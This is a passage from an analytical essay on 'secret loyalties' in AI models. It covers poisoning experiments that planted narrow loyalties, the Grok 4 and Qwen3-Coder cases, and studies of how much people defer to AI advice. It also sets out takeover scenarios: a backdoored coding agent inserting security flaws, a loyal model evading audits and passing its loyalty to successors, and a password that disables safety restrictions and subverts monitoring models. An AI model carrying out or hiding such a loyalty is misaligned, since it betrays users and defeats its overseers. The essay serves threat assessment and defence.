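The loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, far more data than a simple backdoor needed. When Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, it did so every time after 896 examples. This supports the conjecture in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that goals need more poisoned data than fixed responses, although it is a single comparison. The essay also mentions that models sometimes pick up surprisingly broad goals from very little data, which is evidence against the conjecture.

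If the conjecture is right, an insider or a company that supplies training data would have a better chance of carrying out this attack than an outsider. An outsider might place 250 documents on the public web, but would find it much harder to get tens of thousands of carefully written conversations into a developer's data unnoticed. Mixing the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones did not prevent the attack. When poisoned conversations made up only 3.125% of the data, the model still showed the loyalty 55.5% of the time, though the total number it saw stayed about the same.

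The 70% figure probably overstates how often such a model would show the loyalty in use. An automated tester was given the politician's identity and the right conditions, and in its new conversations with the three models they showed the loyalty only 40–50% of the time. The tester held just 20 conversations with each model, and the unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

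### Three conditions for a dangerous loyalty

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to do serious harm.

Banerjee thinks the loyalty condition is already met or nearly so. Models understand, or soon will, what a principal wants. But training could still produce a different disposition from the intended one. In research on "emergent misalignment", models fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. A model meant to favour North Korea's leader in a few conversations might likewise end up praising dictators everywhere, which people would soon notice.

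Banerjee sees little evidence that spillover will stop attackers, and cites Draganov and colleagues as well as Lamerton and Roger, whose models' loyalty stayed within its intended limits. But Lamerton and Roger achieved this partly by including many training examples of when not to act. A version trained without them showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations where the conditions for it were not met and 19% of those about another politician. It was most likely to favour politicians similar to the intended one. Spillover is therefore an obstacle that takes extra work and data to overcome.

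Banerjee is least sure about the concealment condition. A human spy can think in private, but a developer may be able to read a model's written reasoning and monitor all its communication channels. Banerjee expects this advantage to shrink as models become more capable.

Banerjee gives three thresholds for the capability condition, any one of which might be enough: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. Banerjee worries most about the first because it will probably come soonest. A model that trains its successors could pass the loyalty on to them without further help from the attacker. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this threshold is getting closer, though it doesn't show that AI can do the research without people.

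These are conditions for catastrophe, but tampering can benefit whoever does it long before they are met. The supplier only needs a model that favours its bids, and such a model doesn't have to be able to train a successor.

Timing also makes the attack harder. If a training run lasts twelve months and the attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth, three months of legitimate training could wear it away. Banerjee argues that the attacker would have to either make the model resist correction as well or act at the very end of training. But developers keep training leading models after release, so training may have no clear end. Banerjee's argument fits the weakening that Souly and colleagues measured, but it remains untested for broad loyalties because nobody has shown that one can be planted.

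Banerjee also predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do the technical work for them, because planting a loyalty will be too hard for a single researcher. That may be true of a broad loyalty in a leading model, but it no longer holds for narrow loyalties, which Lamerton and Roger made with ordinary fine-tuning methods.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

Researchers deliberately altered the models described so far. When a released model behaves suspiciously, the cause of the behaviour is much less clear. For example, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views when answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the behaviour systematic, though it affected only some of these questions and was fairly narrow on both dimensions, activation and action.

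Some facts fit a planted loyalty. The behaviour favoured one identifiable person, who controlled xAI, and xAI had not told users about it. xAI said the behaviour was unintended, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the claim without the training records.

But xAI's explanation is also plausible. When asked for its opinion on a divisive subject, a model that has information about which company made it might look up what the company's owner thinks, even if no one trained it to. Anyone planting a loyalty would also have had good reason to hide it better. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case only to illustrate what an undisclosed loyalty could look like, and takes no position on whether the behavior was deliberate.

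Even if xAI's leadership had chosen this behaviour deliberately, it would not have been tampering in the sense of an unauthorised change, although it would have been a secret loyalty. The case suggests that such behaviour can arise by accident, so a real attacker could claim that theirs did too, which would lower d.

### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

The second example concerns Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. In October 2026 the security company Hirundo reported that the model wrote weaker code for American customers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the test. Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer named in the instructions changed. Hirundo then attacked each app with a standard set of exploits.

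三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, reports that 70% of the apps Qwen3-Coder generated for "a US defense contractor" were hackable, compared with 59% of those for "a Chinese defense contractor". The apps for the American contractor were therefore 19% more likely to be hackable.

Hirundo built 190 apps for each customer. If each app counts as an independent trial, a gap of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. If the customer's name made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 40 tests. This evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, especially since Hirundo made several comparisons, all using the same programming task. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that the model "systematically" wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation, but results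 from one task can't establish a systematic pattern.

Other tests found similar effects. Booz Allen (2026), a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. According to Luria, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that it was for the US government, with Qwen3-Coder showing the largest increase, 130%. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise. The gap between 130% and 19% for the same family of models shows how much the result depends on the task, the comparison and what counts as a flaw. Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit.

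Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, because it publishes a modified version of the model that it says fixes the problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November 2026.

If the gap is real, someone could have planted it, but it could also be a side effect of political training. Hirundo reports that the gap disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, which may well be true, but the result doesn't show how the weakness got there. If training on insecure code can change a model's attitude to violence, training a model to take Beijing's side in political questions might make it write worse code for Beijing's opponents, even if nobody intended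 that. Such a side effect would explain why the gap disappeared at least as well as a planted backdoor would.

As with Grok 4, a deliberate choice by the developer would be a secret loyalty but not unauthorised tampering. Repeating the test on many tasks, with customers from countries on good, neutral and bad terms with China, would show whether the effect is real and depends on those relations. Only evidence about the training could show whether anyone intended it.

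Whatever its cause, the effect would be of limited use to an attacker, who could have broken into most of the apps anyway. With the Chinese contractor's name in the instructions, 59 of every 100 apps were hackable, and the American name added 11 more.

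## When a changed model changes the decision

A supplier gains from a model that favours its bid only if the agency awards it a contract that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The share of targeted decisions that change in this way, f, depends on how close the decisions would have been without tampering and how far the tampering shifts the model's output.

### Flipping the borderline cases

Suppose a model scores 100,000 applicants for a grant. The scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone with at least 60 passes. Someone alters the model to add two points to every score. The 2,000 applicants who scored at least 58 but less than 60 now pass. The outcome stays the same for the 58,000 who scored lower and the 40,000 who had already passed. If reviewers check the 2,000 changed cases and reverse 70% of them, 600 wrong decisions remain, and f, the share of decisions changed, falls from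 2% to 0.6%.

The same shift flips more cases when scores cluster around the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding two points flips about 7,900 cases.

Reviewers are also least useful against small shifts. An applicant who deserves a 59 looks much like one who deserves a 61, so a reviewer has little reason to object when the model passes the weaker one. A 70% reversal rate is therefore probably too high for a subtle change. Adding 20 points would flip 20,000 cases in the original example, but many of those applicants would be plainly unsuitable, so reviewers would be more likely to object.

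Most attackers care about far fewer applicants. A fraud ring with 500 of its own people in the pool would gain ten passes from the two-point shift, or three after review. A backdoor that raised the pass rate by 20 points only for the ring's applications would gain it 100 passes before review, and the overall pass rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points.

### When the model acts alone

If nobody reviews the output, all 2,000 flipped decisions stand until someone complains. An applicant the model wrongly refuses has a reason to appeal, but one it wrongly approves usually keeps quiet. An attacker who wants approvals is therefore less likely to have them reversed than one who wants refusals.

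Even then, the model may not control the whole decision. For example, a bank's limit on transfer size, written in ordinary code, still applies whatever score the model gives the transaction.

Many organisations keep a person involved in decisions that use AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. The other companies rely on a reviewer to notice a bad recommendation.

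### When a person approves the recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested how well that works in hiring. They gave 528 people a series of vacancies and four minutes to pick three of five candidates for each. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four, two White and two from another racial group, were about equally good. Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI advice or with balanced advice. But when a simulated AI recommended only candidates of one race for well-paid jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, their choices closely matched it. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

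The candidates were equally qualified, so these participants could follow the AI without choosing a less qualified one. The experiment is good evidence about close decisions, like those between 58 and 60 in the grant example, but it doesn't show that people would accept a plainly worse candidate.

Trials with doctors are more informative about that, because a diagnosis can be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six invented patients. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions. The other half could consult suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. Doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM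 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over all six patients, including three for whom the advice was sound. If the errors did harm only in the cases where they appeared, they prevented a correct diagnosis in about 37% of those cases.

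Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got a similar figure with a different design. Their 46 doctors first answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change theirs. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

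Whether doctors switched to the AI's wrong answer depended mostly on its sources. They switched in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none seemed to. The numbers are small, and the AI made these errors without tampering, but the results suggest that a planted error would be more likely to change a decision if real documents appeared to support it.

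Trust built up beforehand may matter even more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

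A model with a backdoor could earn trust over months by giving good advice whenever the trigger is absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A rare trigger limits how many decisions the attacker can affect, but it may raise f for each of them.

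An experiment by Kahn and colleagues gives more reason to trust human review. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadets could revise their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people of similar age who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the other group.

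Those percentages understate the risk, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, their estimates rose to about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Users would be told the same about a tampered model that had passed its developer's tests.

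The chance that wrong advice replaces a right answer ranged from about 8% among the cadets to about 75% among the least experienced radiologists, so no single value of f fits all reviewed decisions.

How often people overrule a model doesn't establish how often changing the model would change their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time, but many of them would presumably have made the same decision without it. In a laboratory study covered by the same review, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The judges in the trial also didn't necessarily overrule the tool when it was wrong, since their error rates about reoffending were no different from those of judges who didn't have it. Overruling 30% of recommendations therefore doesn't mean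 that judges would catch 30% of planted errors.

Reviewing code is different again, because a program can work correctly and still contain a security flaw. Developers use AI coding tools partly to type less and finish sooner, according to research cited in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), a laboratory study of how professional developers respond to poisoned coding assistants. A reviewer in a similar hurry may check only that the code runs.

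### When the model informs a longer deliberation

A model that supplies only background material has less direct influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that the chatbot was steering doctors and found none. The notes of doctors who had its help did not differ significantly from those of doctors who didn't, in diagnosis, tests, treatment or anything else they compared. This tempers the results of the experiments with invented patients. But nobody had altered the chatbot to give bad advice, so its influence may have gone unseen because it matched what the doctors would have done anyway.

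Discussion with a biased model can noticeably shift a person's decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants discussed their draft budgets with a chatbot that had secretly been given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.5% of the budget into veterans' services and took 5.7% out of education. Participants who recognised the bias were still influenced by it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and the budgets were hypothetical.

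A real budget would pass through a committee, which would reduce the effect of a bias in one member but amplify a bias shared by all of them. Suppose five members vote independently on two suppliers, and each is equally likely to choose either. One member then reads a biased briefing that makes a vote for the first supplier 10 percentage points more likely. That vote matters only if the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time, so the supplier's chance of winning rises by 3.75 points, from 50% to 53.75%. If all five members read the same briefing, its chance rises by about 18 points, to about 68%.

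### Open and covert persuasion

An attacker also has to keep the influence hidden, which limits how strongly the model can push. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly against their view.

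The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one.

Limited exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it. But users who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded than the rest. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot typically spent 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

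Someone who had altered only the model's weights would have had even fewer chances, because they couldn't have redesigned the website. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had encountered the argument, the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service to prompt more relevant conversations. They estimate that without these additions, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

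Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. An attacker who made the model argue harder or more often would gain influence but risk earlier discovery, which would shorten T.

The experiment may understate what tampering could do, because Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions, not its training. They note that extra training can make a model more persuasive. On the other hand, they chose basic income because few people hold firm views about it and it relates to many everyday subjects. Elections offer fewer chances to persuade. In one week of September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures that they cite.

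Opinions are an imperfect guide to decisions, however. A voter may have formed a view of basic income over years, and never asked the chatbot to change it. But an official who asks a model to compare two bids may have no view yet, and wants a recommendation on exactly the point the attacker cares about.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a decision of this kind in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

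| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Correct detection of promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| It tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| It tried to persuade and to hide the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

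Hiding the attempt cut the effect roughly in half, from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. That is a much smaller reduction than in the political experiment, and it leaves an attacker with a substantial f. But the stakes were tiny. Most readers gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. People who care so little about a choice are presumably easier to steer than an official who has to justify a contract.

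Tampering is also harder to keep secret when it affects more customers. When the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, 14.6% of readers still reported some bias. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 customers becomes suspicious is about 96%. Many similar complaints might prompt the developer to investigate, though one customer's suspicion isn't proof of tampering.

### Small biases and grave decisions

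A bias too small to notice in any one decision can still matter in total, as with the 10,000 buyers who all consulted one model. In the grant example, the 600 wrong passes that survive review are nearly four times the normal random variation in the number of passes among 100,000 applicants (about 155). An auditor who knew the correct pass rate would notice the excess. If 100 separate offices each handled 1,000 of the applicants, each would have about six extra passes, well within its normal variation of about 15. Somebody would then have to combine the offices' records to detect the bias.

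Small biases can also add up within a single decision. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts who rely on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary. Suppose an analyst estimates an enemy's usable missiles by multiplying five quantities, such as the number of bases and the share of launchers that work. If the model makes each figure 5% too low, the final estimate is 23% too low. Independent random errors of 5% would partly cancel and typically leave the estimate off by about 11%.

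A government deciding whether to go to war doesn't usually rely on one estimate. It can consult other agencies and allies, and officials who disagree have a strong incentive to find mistakes. Such decisions are also rare, so tampering has few chances to work. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States and other countries have policies to keep people in charge of the use of force. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration that calls for training military staff not to rely too heavily on AI.

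These checks are valuable only if they fail independently. If three reviewers in turn each catch 70% of the errors that reach them, only 54 of the 2,000 flipped grant decisions survive. If the second and third reviewers just ask the same altered model for a second opinion, they may catch nothing, leaving 600. Time pressure also weakens the checks, as with Maven's hundreds of strikes a day.

The two best-known catastrophic scenarios avoid these checks, because neither depends on changing one grave decision that everybody is watching.

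### A coding agent that weakens an economy's software

The first is Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, which relies on an assumption at each step. In it, Chinese intelligence officers poison a leading coding model at a time when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. The altered model adds security flaws when it detects signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. The flaws look like ordinary mistakes, for example in how a program handles unusual logins, and the officers later use them to attack many systems at once.

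| Step | Assumption it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The poison changes the released agent | The backdoor survives filtering and post-training | Simple backdoors entered base models easily, but those of Souly and colleagues did not survive post-training |
| The agent adds flaws only to American software | It recognises the setting reliably | AISLE's altered models targeted one operating system, but their maker trained them directly |
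| The flaws reach working systems | Reviewers and security scanners miss them | Plausible for one subtle flaw, harder for thousands |
| The officers find the flaws | They can locate them in code they mostly can't see | Knowing what kind of flaw to look for helps; insiders could help more |
| They attack many systems at once | Enough flaws remain open and useful at the same time | No comparable case |
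| Nobody identifies the cause for nine months | Investigators treat each flaw as an ordinary bug | Depends on the number of flaws |

The last assumption conflicts with the scale of the attack. Suppose each flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found and traced to the model within nine months. With 100 flaws, the chance that nobody discovers the tampering is 90%. With 10,000, it is less than 1 in 20,000. Banerjee and Aarne's attackers deal with this by keeping the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. The attack then doesn't make American software much weaker overall, and its main benefit to the attackers is knowing which mistakes to look for.

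If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 26% of the time. At 50% each, it would succeed less than 2% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, and the steps aren't independent. For example, a developer that fails to filter the data may also be slow to trace the flaws.

A spy agency that wants access to just one defence contractor could benefit from a single flaw, without attacking the whole economy at once. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption might gain from being discovered, because companies in the scenario have to treat everything written in the previous nine months as suspect and rewrite much of it, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaws.

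### A model that passes on its loyalty

The second scenario is about AI research. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes a secretly loyal model that works at an AI company and tampers with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all the company's most advanced systems serve the same principal and help that principal seize power. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar danger without a human attacker, in which a model that has developed unintended goals passes them on to its successor.

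Davidson's chain starts with a broad loyalty, which nobody has yet shown how to plant and which must then get past the company's audits. In January 2026, Davidson thought that audits which only question a model could probably catch such a loyalty at the time. Lamerton and Roger later found that these audits mostly missed their narrow loyalty, so his confidence looks too high for narrow cases. Broad loyalties might be easier to catch because they affect more of what a model does, or harder because the model could recognise a test.

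AI must also do almost all of the company's research. Davidson thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at that work. While people still choose the data and examine unexpected results, a model that tampers with its successor has to hide the changes from them.

The loyalty must also survive repeated copying. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing it on intact, it has a 59% chance of lasting through five generations, but only a 3% chance if the odds are 50% each time. A capable model might improve these odds by checking and correcting its successors, but other models and staff would have repeated opportunities to notice.

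Finally, the loyal systems must be able to seize power despite opposition from governments, rival companies and any models that don't share the loyalty. This assumption depends as much on the balance of power as on AI, and it is more plausible if one company is far ahead of the others.

The company can stop the attack before then. Davidson recommends preventing anyone from swapping the released model for another, auditing every model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. He thinks companies will more likely than not have all three measures by the time the attack could be catastrophic, partly because advanced AI could help build them. But when he wrote, he suspected that leading companies had only the audits. If so, an attacker might not need to poison any data, because replacing the released weights with a secretly loyal version would probably be easier.

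Davidson also describes a version that doesn't need a loyal model at the start. The attacker plants a password that removes a model's safety restrictions, and an insider later uses the unrestricted model to insert a loyalty into its successors. The insider could also use the password to take over the models that are supposed to report such an attack. Davidson finds this version much less worrying than a model that is already loyal, but possibly much harder to defend against. The attack also avoids the most speculative step, because the first model needs only an ordinary backdoor and a person supplies the goal.

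## Who would gain, and what they have done so far

The intelligence officers and the company insider in these two scenarios are imaginary. Real attackers want different things and have different amounts to lose, so g and L vary among them. Banerjee and Aarne rank four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI systems with goals of their own. They explain why they leave out criminals. The ranking also omits companies that promote their products and activists who oppose AI, though both groups have been active.

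| Attacker | Main gain | Loss if identified | Banerjee and Aarne's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Intelligence, military advantage, influence, delay to a rival | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation | Most likely |
| Insiders | A recruiter's money, a cause, revenge, personal power | Job, lawsuits, prison | Moderately likely |
| Terrorist organisations | Propaganda, damage to military systems | Prosecution, or retaliation that ends the group | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |
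| Criminals | Money | Prison | Too little profit |
| Companies promoting products | Sales | Lawsuits, lost reputation | Not ranked |
| Activists | Damage to AI, or protection of their own work | Often little | Not ranked |

### What states have paid to alter shared components

States rank first because they have strong strategic motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. But an attack on American companies can bring retaliation if investigators trace it, and even a rich state has a limited stock of secret software flaws, which it may not want to use up on a minor target.

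A case outside AI gives some idea of what a state will pay. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had paid the security company RSA $10m to make a particular random-number generator the default in its encryption software. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict, and cryptographers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose this generator's constants might be able to predict its output. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The sum was trivial for the NSA but, according to Reuters, more than a third of the relevant RSA division's revenue the previous year. RSA adopted the generator in 2004 and told customers to stop using it in 2013. If the report is right, the payment works out at about $1.1m for each year of potential access to the communications of everyone who relied on the default.

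In 2012 someone else exploited the same generator by getting into the code of Juniper Networks, whose firewalls also used it, and replacing one of the constants with their own. Juniper didn't find the change until 2015. A state that plants a weakness in a shared component may therefore also harm its own side, which reduces its gain. The same would apply to a backdoor in a model that its own agencies use.

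Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The worm reached many thousands of other computers but did no damage there, because only the plant's particular equipment triggered its attack. It exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which suggests that states will use scarce resources when the target matters enough.

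An attack in 2020 came closer to tampering with a training pipeline. Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, and inserted a backdoor into an update while the company's own systems were assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it out. About 18,000 customers received it, but the officers went on to exploit only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. They presumably judged that the other customers were not worth the added risk of discovery. Nobody noticed the attack for about nine months. In April 2021, partly in response, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. The Russian service probably found that acceptable in return for months of access to government networks.

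Nobody has established who was behind the XZ Utils backdoor, though many researchers suspect a state because the attacker was so patient. The attacker gained almost nothing, because an engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long before the altered version had spread beyond test releases of Linux. At the earlier estimate of $300,000 in labour, $10m would pay for 33 such attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 82%. The attempts wouldn't be independent, since discovering one would make maintainers more suspicious of others, but a state could afford to fail many times.

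These cases support the ranking, with one reservation. The people who wrote Stuxnet could work out what their code would do and test it on similar machines, but someone who poisons a training run has much less control over the result, so a state should value the attempt less. If the chance of success is 5%, spending $10m makes sense only when success is worth at least $200m.

### The Pravda network

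The largest known campaign that may be aimed at training data comes from Russia. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". The sites hardly seem meant for human readers. They produce no original reporting and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

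The volume is large enough to matter. If the articles average 300 tokens, a year's output comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.01% of a training set of 10 trillion. That is about ten times the share of false vaccine articles that was enough to measurably increase a medical model's errors. But much of the network's text is duplicated, and developers remove duplicates. They can also block the sites, whose addresses are public. TildeOpen's developers did so, and believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda out of a language model's training data. If they were right, the articles may well have reached other models.

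Exposure hasn't deterred whoever runs the network, since most of the 3.6 million articles appeared after VIGINUM had named it. The European Union has since sanctioned the network, but Russia was already under heavy sanctions, so L is close to zero even though d is close to 1.

Whether the campaign works is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that figure because NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating the claims even though they had identified them as disinformation.

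*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a test from April 2025 in which researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, on subjects such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The paper attributes these results to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. On this view, the chatbots were citing what their search engines found, and training had little to do with it.

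That explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported false claims used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 (13.5% of its answers), but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini's errors might have come from other websites, from its training or from hallucination, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate these causes, as would comparing models trained before and after the network started publishing.

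Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, also notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, attributes some chatbot errors to stories that reached search results after passing through many outlets, and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems. A state that fills a data void with its own articles has influenced the chatbot's answer, even if the model's weights stay the same.

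The evidence best supports the view that the network has had a small effect through search, which makes it a run-time attack as far as anyone has shown. No one has measured its effect through training. The models in the test are also several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### State media in the training data

The evidence that governments influence models through training is much stronger for ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that trace the effect of government control of the press to the text that models learn from. In two of them, commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions to questions asked in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

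The influence can be greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state-media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur, the language of a Muslim minority in western China. Relatively few people will ever ask a chatbot a question in Uyghur, so n is small, but the Chinese government may care a great deal about what those people read.

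Publishing a newspaper isn't tampering, even if a government controls every word in it. The articles are public, and governments had reasons to print them long before language models existed. For the same reasons, the articles' influence on models costs a government almost nothing extra and is hard to punish. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a stronger incentive to use media control to shape what models say. A government that already runs hundreds of outlets could start writing some articles to influence models, and outsiders would struggle to tell those articles from the rest.

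### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of someone disrupting AI training from the inside took place at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. TechNode (2024) reported that the company accused him of altering code to interfere with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10m. ByteDance called the rumours of huge losses and 8,000 affected chips seriously exaggerated, and said that its main AI models had not been harmed, according to DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026).

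Tian gave his version in a podcast in October 2026, and 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares it with an account by former colleagues. He admits using a program written with GPT's help to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He says the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and the team's leader had done nothing about it. He denies that he wanted computing power for himself.

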